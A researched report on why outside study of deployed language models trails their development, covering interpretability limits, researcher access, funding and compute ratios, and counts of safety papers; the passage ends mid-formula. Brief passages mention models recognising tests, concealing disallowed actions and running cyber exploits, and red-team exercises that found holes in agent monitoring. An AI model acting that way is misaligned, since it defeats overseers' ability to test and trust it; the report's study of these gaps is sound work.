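# Why the study of deployed large language models has trailed their construction: funding, access and the understanding gap

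## What studying a deployed language model requires

A large language model is software that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. It learns the rules it follows from an enormous number of training examples, rather than having them written by a programmer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Research into how these systems behave has lagged behind the work of building them, partly because of money and partly because companies hold most of what a researcher would want to examine. A more basic difficulty is that nobody, including the developers, can explain in any detail how a trained model arrives at a particular answer.

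### From training data to a product

Development starts with text. Workers collect it from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Pre-training comes next, and takes weeks or months on a very large number of specialised chips. What the chips adjust is a neural network: a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, whose output depends on billions of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. For each passage of text the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training program computes a penalty from the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

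$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ is the whole set of weights and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The penalty $L(w)$ is large for a confident wrong guess and almost zero for a confident right one. Calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty. The program moves every weight a small step in that direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then goes on to the next batch of text.

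People can train a language model without knowing what any weight is for, as long as they have a penalty they can compute and enough chips to keep reducing it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually candid account of one such run, at the research group EleutherAI. The group trained the model, which had 20 billion weights, for 150,000 steps on about 3.15 million tokens each, or some 470 billion tokens in total. Searching for the best step size was impractical, so the group interpolated between two values that OpenAI had used for its GPT-3 models. A slip in the code also gave each layer two normalising components where the design called for a single shared one, and by the time anyone noticed, the run was too far along to restart. Smaller experiments suggested that the slip made no difference to performance, so the group judged it harmless without having to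 work out what the extra component did.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or code that runs. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specification. They use the test results to decide when to stop, and don't have to explain those results first.

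The public uses a language model as part of a larger system, and a finding about the model alone may not hold for that system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may also include hidden instructions from the developer and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Developers collect feedback and keep changing these parts after release, so an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

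### The understanding gap

Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, its developers do not know precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the learning algorithm, but the mechanisms that emerge are as hard to predict as the exact shape of a plant on a trellis.

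Developers have every weight of their models on file, but the models are still hard to understand because training packs more concepts into a network than it has neurons (its basic processing units), so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers partly overcame this with sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons that match cleaner concepts, and identified more than 30 million of these concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If he is right, the 30 million are about 3 per cent of the total at most, and a list of concepts does not explain how they combine. Researchers traced a few such combinations by hand. In one, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

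The understanding gap is the difference between what developers can make a model do and what anyone can explain or predict about its behaviour. Testing seems to be enough for faults that lie entirely in the behaviour, such as a wrong dose, and doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. But Amodei argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is concealing something, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it hopes to sell explainable models to industries that will pay for them, though this does not affect whether his argument is sound.

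He set a goal that by 2027 interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) should reliably detect most model problems. Two company teams have since narrowed their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of mechanisms to safety work likely to matter within 18 months. Neither team's shift amounts to abandoning the 2027 goal, which was about detecting faults, but complete explanation is no longer the main aim of either team.

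Lindsey's reasons suggest that the need has grown. Researchers had learned a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He expects this to work less well because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Amodei wrote in the 2025 essay that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking outside somewhat artificial experiments, but Lindsey has since listed cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

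Amodei himself has become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued that AI's growing role in building its successors could outrun developers' ability to understand and control them, and he called for slower progress. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the uses he proposes for the extra time include interpretability and longer testing.

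### Four kinds of access

What an outsider can learn about a deployed model depends on the access its developer allows. For example, a doctor might suspect that a health chatbot sends men with chest pain to the emergency department more often than women who describe the same symptoms, and ask a researcher to investigate.

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. Any customer has it, and it is enough to test whether a chatbot gives different advice to men and women with chest pain. The researcher writes pairs of descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex, and submits each many times because the system chooses its words partly at random. Clinicians who do not know the patient's sex grade the replies. Suppose the chatbot urges emergency care in 400 of 500 replies about men and 360 of 500 about women. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent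 margin of error of about 5 points if the replies are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The clinicians must still judge whether the difference is medically justified, and the researcher cannot tell whether it comes from the model, the developer's hidden instructions or a filter that tones down alarming replies. The paired descriptions may also look like a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

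Grey-box access also gives her some limited internal information: output probabilities, some activations (the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input) or a restricted form of fine-tuning. With output probabilities, she needs much less sampling. She can read off how likely a reply is to open with an instruction to call an ambulance, and detect a difference of half a percentage point that would be lost in the noise of 500 replies. If the developer allows fine-tuning, she can train the model on a few hundred balanced cases and see whether the difference goes away. That would show whether the fault is easy to correct, but not where it came from.

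White-box access means being able to see all of a model's weights, activations and gradients (the derivatives used in training) and to modify the model freely. A researcher who has used paired prompts to show that the word "woman" changes a model's advice can then look for the cause inside the model. Perhaps "woman" activates something like "anxiety", which makes the reply less urgent. To test this, she suppresses the "anxiety" pattern, keeps the prompt the same, and checks whether the advice changes.

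Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that might help an investigator find such a pattern. It uses gradients to estimate how small changes in one layer's activations would alter what the model computes later, averages the estimates over many positions in many texts, and discards groups of activations that give poor readings. The output is a list of the concepts the model represents at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Experiments are needed to determine whether tools like this help investigators in practice.

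Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results and staff. With it, the researcher could read the hidden instructions and the filter's code, which might settle in an afternoon what the black-box experiment left open. She could also search the training text for women's heart attacks blamed on nerves, and ask whether the company's own tests had found the difference before release. Skewed text would only suggest a cause, since proving it would require retraining the model without that text. This access is separate from white-box access rather than a step above it, so a researcher can have either the documents or the weights without the other.

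Even with all of this, she would still not know how many women with chest pain had consulted the chatbot. For that she needs telemetry, the records of a system in use. Real conversations are less tidy than vignettes. Users mention their sex halfway through or never, ask on behalf of a parent, or come back the next morning, and the system may draw on an earlier conversation. Only telemetry can show how often such conversations happen and whether the difference appears in them. It is weaker evidence about causes than the paired experiment, because the men and women who write in will differ in age, symptoms and phrasing. It also does not show who went on to have a heart attack, because the records end with the conversation.

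Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that outside scrutinisers should have base models, related models from the same family, the components of the deployed system, background information, the ability to fine-tune, and third-party data on the model's effects.

### How developers closed their models

Researchers once had more access to the leading models than they do now. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but it released the four sizes in stages between February and November, and by the end anyone could download the full model. In 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let approved applicants use the model through a programming interface, which moved outsiders from white-box access to grey-box at best.

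By 2022 dozens of large language models existed, and Black and colleagues found that their owners almost always sold access through an interface, granted it on request or shared the models with nobody. They objected that many properties of large models do not exist in small ones, so researchers without a large model cannot study those properties. They also argued that secrecy in the name of safety was not enough to prevent misuse and mostly kept people outside a few organisations from probing the models. Their comparison of their own model with GPT-3 relied on an unconfirmed estimate of the GPT-3 models' sizes, and they could afford only part of the testing. They called the difference in training data almost certainly the biggest known unknown in the comparison. In March 2023 OpenAI went further, leaving GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical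 report and citing competition and safety as its reasons.

Safety is a reason not to release a model's weights to everyone, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a vetted researcher on a secure machine, or to keep quiet about how a company ran its tests. The GPT-NeoX group, which was releasing its own model, offered its view of misuse as a belief and did not test it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a leak is irreversible, whereas a developer can restrict or recall a model that it runs behind an interface. The argument for caution has since grown stronger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

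In late 2026, developers differ in how much access they give outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of their leading models but keep the weights. Developers sometimes also delay a model's release. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts the delay of Anthropic's Mythos among the company's costly choices. Most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers who grant more access do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Anthropic has promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, though often without the training data. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tool shows the effect of these differences. It came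 out of an Anthropic programme and its code is public, but the public demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders cannot use the tool on Anthropic's own model, Claude.

### How much study, by whom, and of what

Complaints that research has fallen behind tend to conflate how much study is done, how independent it is and how much of it concerns systems in actual use. Research can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but have little independence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A university group that analyzes an open-weight model is independent, but may learn nothing about the chatbot that patients consult.

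Independence is also a matter of degree. Anderljung and colleagues would ask who selects and pays the evaluators, who sets their questions and methods, who grants access, and who decides what happens to the results. A company that controls any one of these can steer the outcome, and one that controls access can block the study.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Budgets, chips and headcounts measure effort, but not whether researchers were free to publish unwelcome results. Counts of published papers measure output. Author affiliations give a rough idea of independence, and the papers' subjects show how many deal with deployed systems, but a count misses whatever companies don't publish. Experiments that give some investigators more access than others can show how useful the extra access is, but not how many people have it. Evidence about real use has to come from observing products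 from outside or from telemetry, and the company decides who sees the telemetry. Embedded evaluators may see both the deployed system and its records, but only one company at a time and on terms that the company has accepted.

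## Spending, computing power and staff on each side

Nobody tracks total spending on building language models or on studying them, so any comparison has to rely on figures that companies, charities and governments compiled for other purposes. By all of these figures, building gets much more money than studying, but the gap ranges from seven times to ten thousand times depending on which two figures one compares.

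### The cost of building

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. The money goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them, but the total is a poor measure of what building models costs, because Amazon's part also pays for warehouses and three of the four companies rent out computing power to other businesses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025 for its research, training and products combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

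A single training run costs far less than a fleet of data centres. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost grows about 3.5-fold each year. The cost of a run excludes earlier experiments and the salaries of the staff who designed it.

Company accounts fall between these extremes. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and serving free users cost at most an estimated $640 million. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's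 own use of Claude, nearly five times the $1.20 billion of a year earlier.

### The money for studying

Foundations and wealthy individuals fund much of the study of models outside companies. Public grant records and funders' own statements suggest that they gave around $550 million to AI safety in 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). For 2026, funders' plans and half-year totals add up to roughly $1.8 billion. Both sums are best guesses and include some money counted twice, because funds often give to one another. They also include much spending on other work, such as policy, training courses and protection against engineered diseases. About $250 million of the 2026 total should come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so not all of this money is independent of the companies.

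Governments have put in smaller sums. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into a new taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Both figures are starting sums, not current annual budgets.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the clearest accounts of any outside group. It is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page of figures from the group's tax filings, gives its 2024 income as $13.6 million, nearly all of it donations, and its spending as $8.2 million. In August 2026 the group announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months,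 more than five times its income for all of 2024.

A commitment is a promise of money, though, and can cover several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million from a group of donors for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation. About $17 million of this was for METR, which is more than its whole income for that year, so at least part of it must have been recorded as income in another year. Some of the $71 million will probably be recorded in a different year too.

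METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funders include the British institute, so adding government and charitable spending together would count that money twice. AI companies also give METR free use of their models. METR describes this support as significant, and its income figures presumably leave it out.

Epoch AI's general grants from Coefficient Giving also grew, from $8.5 million in April 2025 to $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch collects data on the industry and builds tests for models, so only part of this money pays for studying how a deployed system behaves.

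### Working out the ratio

Dividing the four companies' capital plans by METR's commitments gives

$$\frac{\$725{,}000\text{ million}}{\$71\text{ million}} \approx 10{,}200,$$

whereas dividing the price of an illustrative $500 million training run by the same commitments gives

$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{\$71\text{ million}} \approx 7.$$

Anthropic's accounts allow two more comparisons, which at least set six months of one organisation's money against six months of another's.

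| Compared with METR's $71 million | Amount | Ratio | Main trouble with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital plans of four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 1 to 10,200 | Much of the equipment will serve customers |
| One illustrative training run | $500 million | 1 to 7 | Leaves out earlier experiments and staff |
| Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 1 to 126 | Includes serving customers |
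| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | 1 to 84 or more | Includes Anthropic's own safety work |

None of these ratios is definitive. METR is one organisation, and a comparison could just as reasonably start from the $1.8 billion that funders may give to AI safety this year, about a 400th of the capital plans. That figure would include a lot of work unrelated to examining models, and it would leave out what the companies spend on examining their own. The companies' spending may well be the largest part of the total, but they mostly do not disclose it.

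The two sides are closer in growth rate than in total spending. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5 times a year, it grows about twelvefold in two years. If METR raised as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its total for the year would be about $142 million, roughly ten times its 2024 income. This overstates METR's growth, because the 2026 figure counts pledges and the 2024 figure counts money received, but its funding has come close to keeping pace with the cost of training the models it evaluates. METR is well known, so its growth is weak evidence of how less famous groups have fared.

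### One company's own split

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's internal spending than about any other company's, but they still know very little. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic's draft share filing did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. Separately, Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July 2026.

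*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives context for that 6 per cent, which rests on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic runs and plans its computing as one shared pool, without separate accounts for each kind of work. If safety had the same share throughout the first half of the year, and if the whole $5.93 billion counted as research, safety work would have used about $360 million of computing, five times what METR raised. Both assumptions are shaky, but the estimate suggests that a company with a modest safety share can outspend the best-funded outsiders.

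Anthropic would not necessarily be spending $360 million on finding out how Claude behaves, because safety research includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its behaviour without necessarily explaining it. The same work may also make the model more useful and so count as ordinary development. Gan points out that an auditor could see how much computing a task used and still struggle to tell whether it was safety or capability research.

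Companies and researchers have proposed much larger shares. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Yoshua Bengio and others argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

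How much more would anyone learn from a larger share? Gan's model needs an answer, and assumes that the speed of learning depends on the share of computing $s$ that safety research gets:

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

At a 5 per cent share, $y = 1$, and at 10 per cent it is about 1.21, so doubling the computing increases learning by about a fifth. The constant half represents what a company learns without dedicated computing, for example by studying the models it has already deployed. Gan chose this formula and did not estimate it from data, so it cannot show how fast returns diminish. But if they diminish at anything like this rate, a spending gap of 84 to 1 would mean a much smaller gap in knowledge, and a company could learn a good deal more about its products by looking at its own records, which outsiders cannot do however much they spend.

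Gan also asks whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from research delays better models, though only by about three days for each percentage point in the model's 18-month scenario. A company loses less from each point if it already devotes more of its computing to research. Above a share of about 64 per cent, Gan finds that taking computing from research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much use customers could make of it. At Anthropic, at least 73 per cent of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the computing should come from capability research.

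That 73 per cent includes free users and staff using Claude for their own work, so Anthropic's true research share might be below 64 per cent. OpenAI seems to have put about half of its 2025 computing into research. At that level, the answer depends on how much computing customers could use once the research was finished. The results also depend on how quickly Gan assumes extra service loses value to customers, and a different assumption can reverse them. The accounts do show that these companies have a large pool of research computing and could use more of it for safety if they wanted to.

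### What outside researchers do with less

Academic projects run on a very different scale. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Using keywords, they identified 6,517 papers on foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes language models. The conferences had accepted 5,889 of these. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

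The median accepted paper used four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and had five authors. In the survey, the median project took 123 days. A few very large projects raised the average to 46 GPUs, but most researchers used one to eight, and this hardly changed over the three years.

Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more highly cited papers. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more strongly with how fast the hardware could do arithmetic. They do not claim that the computing power caused the citations, since a rich university also has a reputation and good connections.

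The amount of computing a project used was not strongly related to whether its senior author worked at a university or a company, or to its field or method. The exception was that papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than papers on later stages. Computing use was also only weakly linked to acceptance. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejected papers, those papers used less computing on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

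This is somewhat encouraging for researchers with only four GPUs, but the sample contains only finished papers. A researcher who needed a thousand GPUs, could not get them and switched to a smaller question appears in the data as someone who needed four. The computing behind ChatGPT does not appear because OpenAI did not submit a paper on it to a conference. So the study shows that universities and companies publish papers with similar computing requirements, but it cannot show that they have similar resources.

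The figures are also incomplete, since only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues could compare a published number with the author's own report for 140 papers. In 65 of them, the author had used more than the paper disclosed, often for unpublished experiments. The survey respondents mostly worked at universities, so the survey is weaker evidence about companies.

The shortage of computing probably hurts some kinds of study much more than others. Researchers need no GPUs of their own to send a chatbot a few thousand questions, because the company supplies them. But proving that skewed training text made a chatbot play down women's chest pain would mean retraining the model without that text, and four GPUs are not enough to retrain a leading model. Black and colleagues, who trained a large model of their own, had the resources for only part of the testing they wanted.

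### Where the researchers work

AI researchers have been moving to industry, partly for its computing power and pay. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Nobody on METR's 2024 tax filing received as much as $280,000, even counting money from related organisations, and as a non-profit METR has no shares to give. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion this autumn, more than double its estimated value in May. An employee with shares in Anthropic could gain more from that increase than anyone on METR's filing received in a year.

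Researchers who join a company can still study models, perhaps better than before, because they have access to the weights and to colleagues who know how the training went. But they lose the freedom to publish whatever they find. The movement of researchers into industry is therefore a better indication of how independent the research is than of how much of it gets done.

Universities still have many researchers in the field. In the sample that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 papers had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. The count assigns each paper to its senior author's institution, so it misses company researchers who worked under a professor. Output per institution was similar, at roughly eight papers for universities and nine for companies, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

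Outside evaluation depends on very few people by comparison. METR names 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leaders and policy staff. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, announced that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found new vulnerabilities. The METR list gives only a sentence on each exercise, so it is hard to judge how serious the problems were. Still, one person found vulnerabilities in three weeks that a company with billions of dollars had missed. More people doing this work might find many more, provided that the companies give them access.

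### Who gains when someone finds a fault

Economists explain that useful research can go unfunded because its findings are a public good. Once somebody publishes a flaw in language models, everyone who uses or builds them can benefit, including people who contributed nothing. A study is worth doing if the total savings across all organisations exceed its cost, but an organisation acting alone will pay for it only if its own savings exceed that cost. For example, a $2 million study that would save each of 50 hospitals $100,000 is worth $5 million altogether, but no single hospital has a financial reason to commission it.

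One objection is that AI companies, unlike the hospitals, can fix faults they find in their own products and keep customers they would have lost. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to a filing reported by The Indian Express, and faults that annoy such customers are expensive. Companies also sometimes give up revenue to be cautious. The same filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The simple version of the public-good argument would explain all of this safety work, because the company itself benefits from it.

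The argument works better for faults that harm third parties. If a model helps someone break into a company that is not an Anthropic customer, the victim cannot respond by switching to another developer. Fear of lawsuits and regulators gives the developer some reason to care, though probably less than the damage would justify. A developer also gains less from finding a fault common to all language models than one specific to its own, since rivals can use the discovery for free. A company that finds a fault may prefer to fix it without disclosing it. Then a second company has to pay to find the same fault, and outsiders never learn how common it was.

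The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's filing calls the returns on its safety investments unclear and says safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. The company also told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. A new model brings in measurable revenue. A study of how the previous model behaves may save money, but nobody can say how much, and customers have often moved to the new model by the time the study is finished.

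Donors can pay for research that no single company would buy, and METR's $71 million shows that some now do so on a large scale. But METR's most ambitious work also required models and information that it could not have bought on the open market. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, for its first Frontier Risk Report, the group used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies use them. The public-good argument explains why outside research is short of money, but it applies less to research that a company can prevent by refusing access.

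### Could AI do the studying?

If skilled people are scarce, AI systems might do some of their work. Gan, the sole author of the paper on computing, used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked all of it. The same may be happening on a larger scale at Anthropic, where safety took 12 per cent of the computing used for AI-driven research in a sample week in July, twice its share of research computing overall. These figures don't show whether the AI systems discovered anything.

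Checking AI models' work may become the bottleneck. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract details from thousands of papers, then had two researchers read 312 of the papers without seeing its answers. The researchers found the number of GPUs in 172 papers, while the model found it in only 116. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models would surely do better at such a simple task. But Hao and colleagues knew about the missing numbers only because two people had also read the papers. Such checks are much harder when the task is to work out why a model misbehaved, because no document contains the answer.

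Research done by AI is also harder to trust when that AI resembles the one under study. An investigator who suspects that Claude conceals things would be unwise to rely on Claude's account of the evidence, and the other leading models come from a handful of companies with similar methods. These companies also control the supply of AI labour. METR gets much of its own free from the developers it evaluates, and they could presumably stop providing it.

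Even reliable AI researchers would help to build models as well as study them. In that July week, the remaining 88 per cent of Anthropic's computing for AI-driven research went to work that the company did not label as safety. If AI labour speeds up all research equally, people will understand each model sooner, but the next one will also arrive sooner.

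## What published research covers and leaves out

Research papers are easier to count than funding because most are public and list their dates and authors. Even so, four estimates of the share of AI research that deals with safety range from about 2 per cent to more than 12 per cent. The estimates use different definitions of safety and compare it with very different bodies of research. None of the headline percentages measures how much research studies AI systems in use, though two of the counts include some evidence on that.

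### Four counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, ran the broadest search for AI safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, or 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. That was still about 2 per cent, because AI research as a whole had grown too.

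ETO has since moved the period forward to 2019–2024. Its page on *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 per cent of the total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation using ETO's figures for all of AI gives roughly 1.85 million articles, so safety's share would now be about 3 per cent. ETO does not state this share, and it revised its underlying data between updates, so the apparent rise may not be real.

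A second count, which appeared online in 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model labelled 2,328 of them as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) and 6.1 per cent in 2025. The share was 8.3 per cent in 2026, but that figure excludes NeurIPS.

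Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, added conferences on language processing and AI ethics, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that safety papers grew from 34 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at who was writing research on generative AI. They collected 9,439 papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them (12.5 per cent) as safety and reliability research.

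| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Method of sorting | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | Broad, with robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier trained on keyword and other rules | About 2% |
| Three-conference count | 55,794 accepted papers, 2019–2026 | Narrow, with fairness and reliability kept separate | One language model | 0.3% rising to 8.3% |
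| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 accepted papers, 2020–2025 | Narrow, with fairness and reliability kept separate | Two passes by language models | 0.5% rising to 6.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Broad, with testing, privacy, bias and policy | Keywords, then a language model | 12.5% |

### Why the percentages differ

ETO used one of the broadest definitions. It includes any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, such as a study of how well a driverless car's camera works in fog. ETO's share is still low because it divides by nearly all English-language publications about AI, and roughly a tenth of those apply AI to medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

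The two conference counts use a much narrower definition. To qualify, a paper must be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Papers on fairness go into an ethics class, and papers on the reliability of ordinary models go into another. A study of whether a health chatbot gives men and women different advice about chest pain would normally count as ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules, however dangerous the advice. The close match between the two counts' figures for 2025 (6.1 and 6.4 per cent) is only weak confirmation. Both counts used models from the same company, DeepSeek, to sort papers into almost the same four classes, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

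Silva and Oduro measured how much depends on the definition by comparing their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The two datasets shared 4,317 papers, of which Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 as safety. Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent of those as safety, 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics. The two pairs agreed much more closely on ethics, where 81 per cent of the labels matched.

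Roytburg and Miller's method explains some of that gap. They selected papers by keyword and used a model to classify each as mainly about ethics or mainly about safety. A paper that used "safe" in another technical sense, such as to describe a cautious method of reinforcement learning, could easily be classified as safety research.

Including fairness also makes the field seem to grow more slowly. If Silva and Oduro had combined ethics and safety, the share would have risen from 5.1 per cent in 2020 to 12.4 per cent in 2025, a little more than doubling, whereas the share of safety alone rose about thirteenfold.

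Strauss and colleagues got the highest overall share partly because their selection criteria were broad. Their keywords for the first selection included "evaluation", "testing" and "benchmarking", so a paper on a new capability test might be counted if the language model used for the second selection also included it. They also searched only generative AI research, which leaves out most of the medical imaging and robotics papers counted in ETO's denominator.

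### Errors from automatic sorting

Nobody can read 69,290 abstracts with care, so all four counts depend on software to sort the papers. Small error rates matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that $p$ is the true share of safety papers, $s$ is the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. The measured share is then

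$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

A hypothetical classifier might catch 90 per cent of safety papers and mislabel 1 per cent of other papers as safety papers. If the true share of safety papers were 0.5 per cent, the measured share would be 1.4 per cent, nearly three times too high. If the true share were 6.4 per cent, the measured share would be 6.7 per cent, which is about right. Thirteenfold growth would look like less than fivefold growth. A steady rate of false positives therefore makes growth look smaller and cannot explain the rise in the conference counts.

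A change in how authors write could explain some of the rise, though. The classifiers use only titles and abstracts. If authors were more likely to present a robustness study as safety work in 2025 than in 2020, the share would rise even if the research had stayed the same. Silva and Oduro partly guarded against this with a second pass, which removed papers where safety was only a side note. It cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 without changing the shape of the trend, but it also used only abstracts.

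That second pass is the least reliable step in their procedure. When they repeated it on a sample with a model from another family, Gemma 4, the two models agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper passed. Most papers do pass, so two models would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

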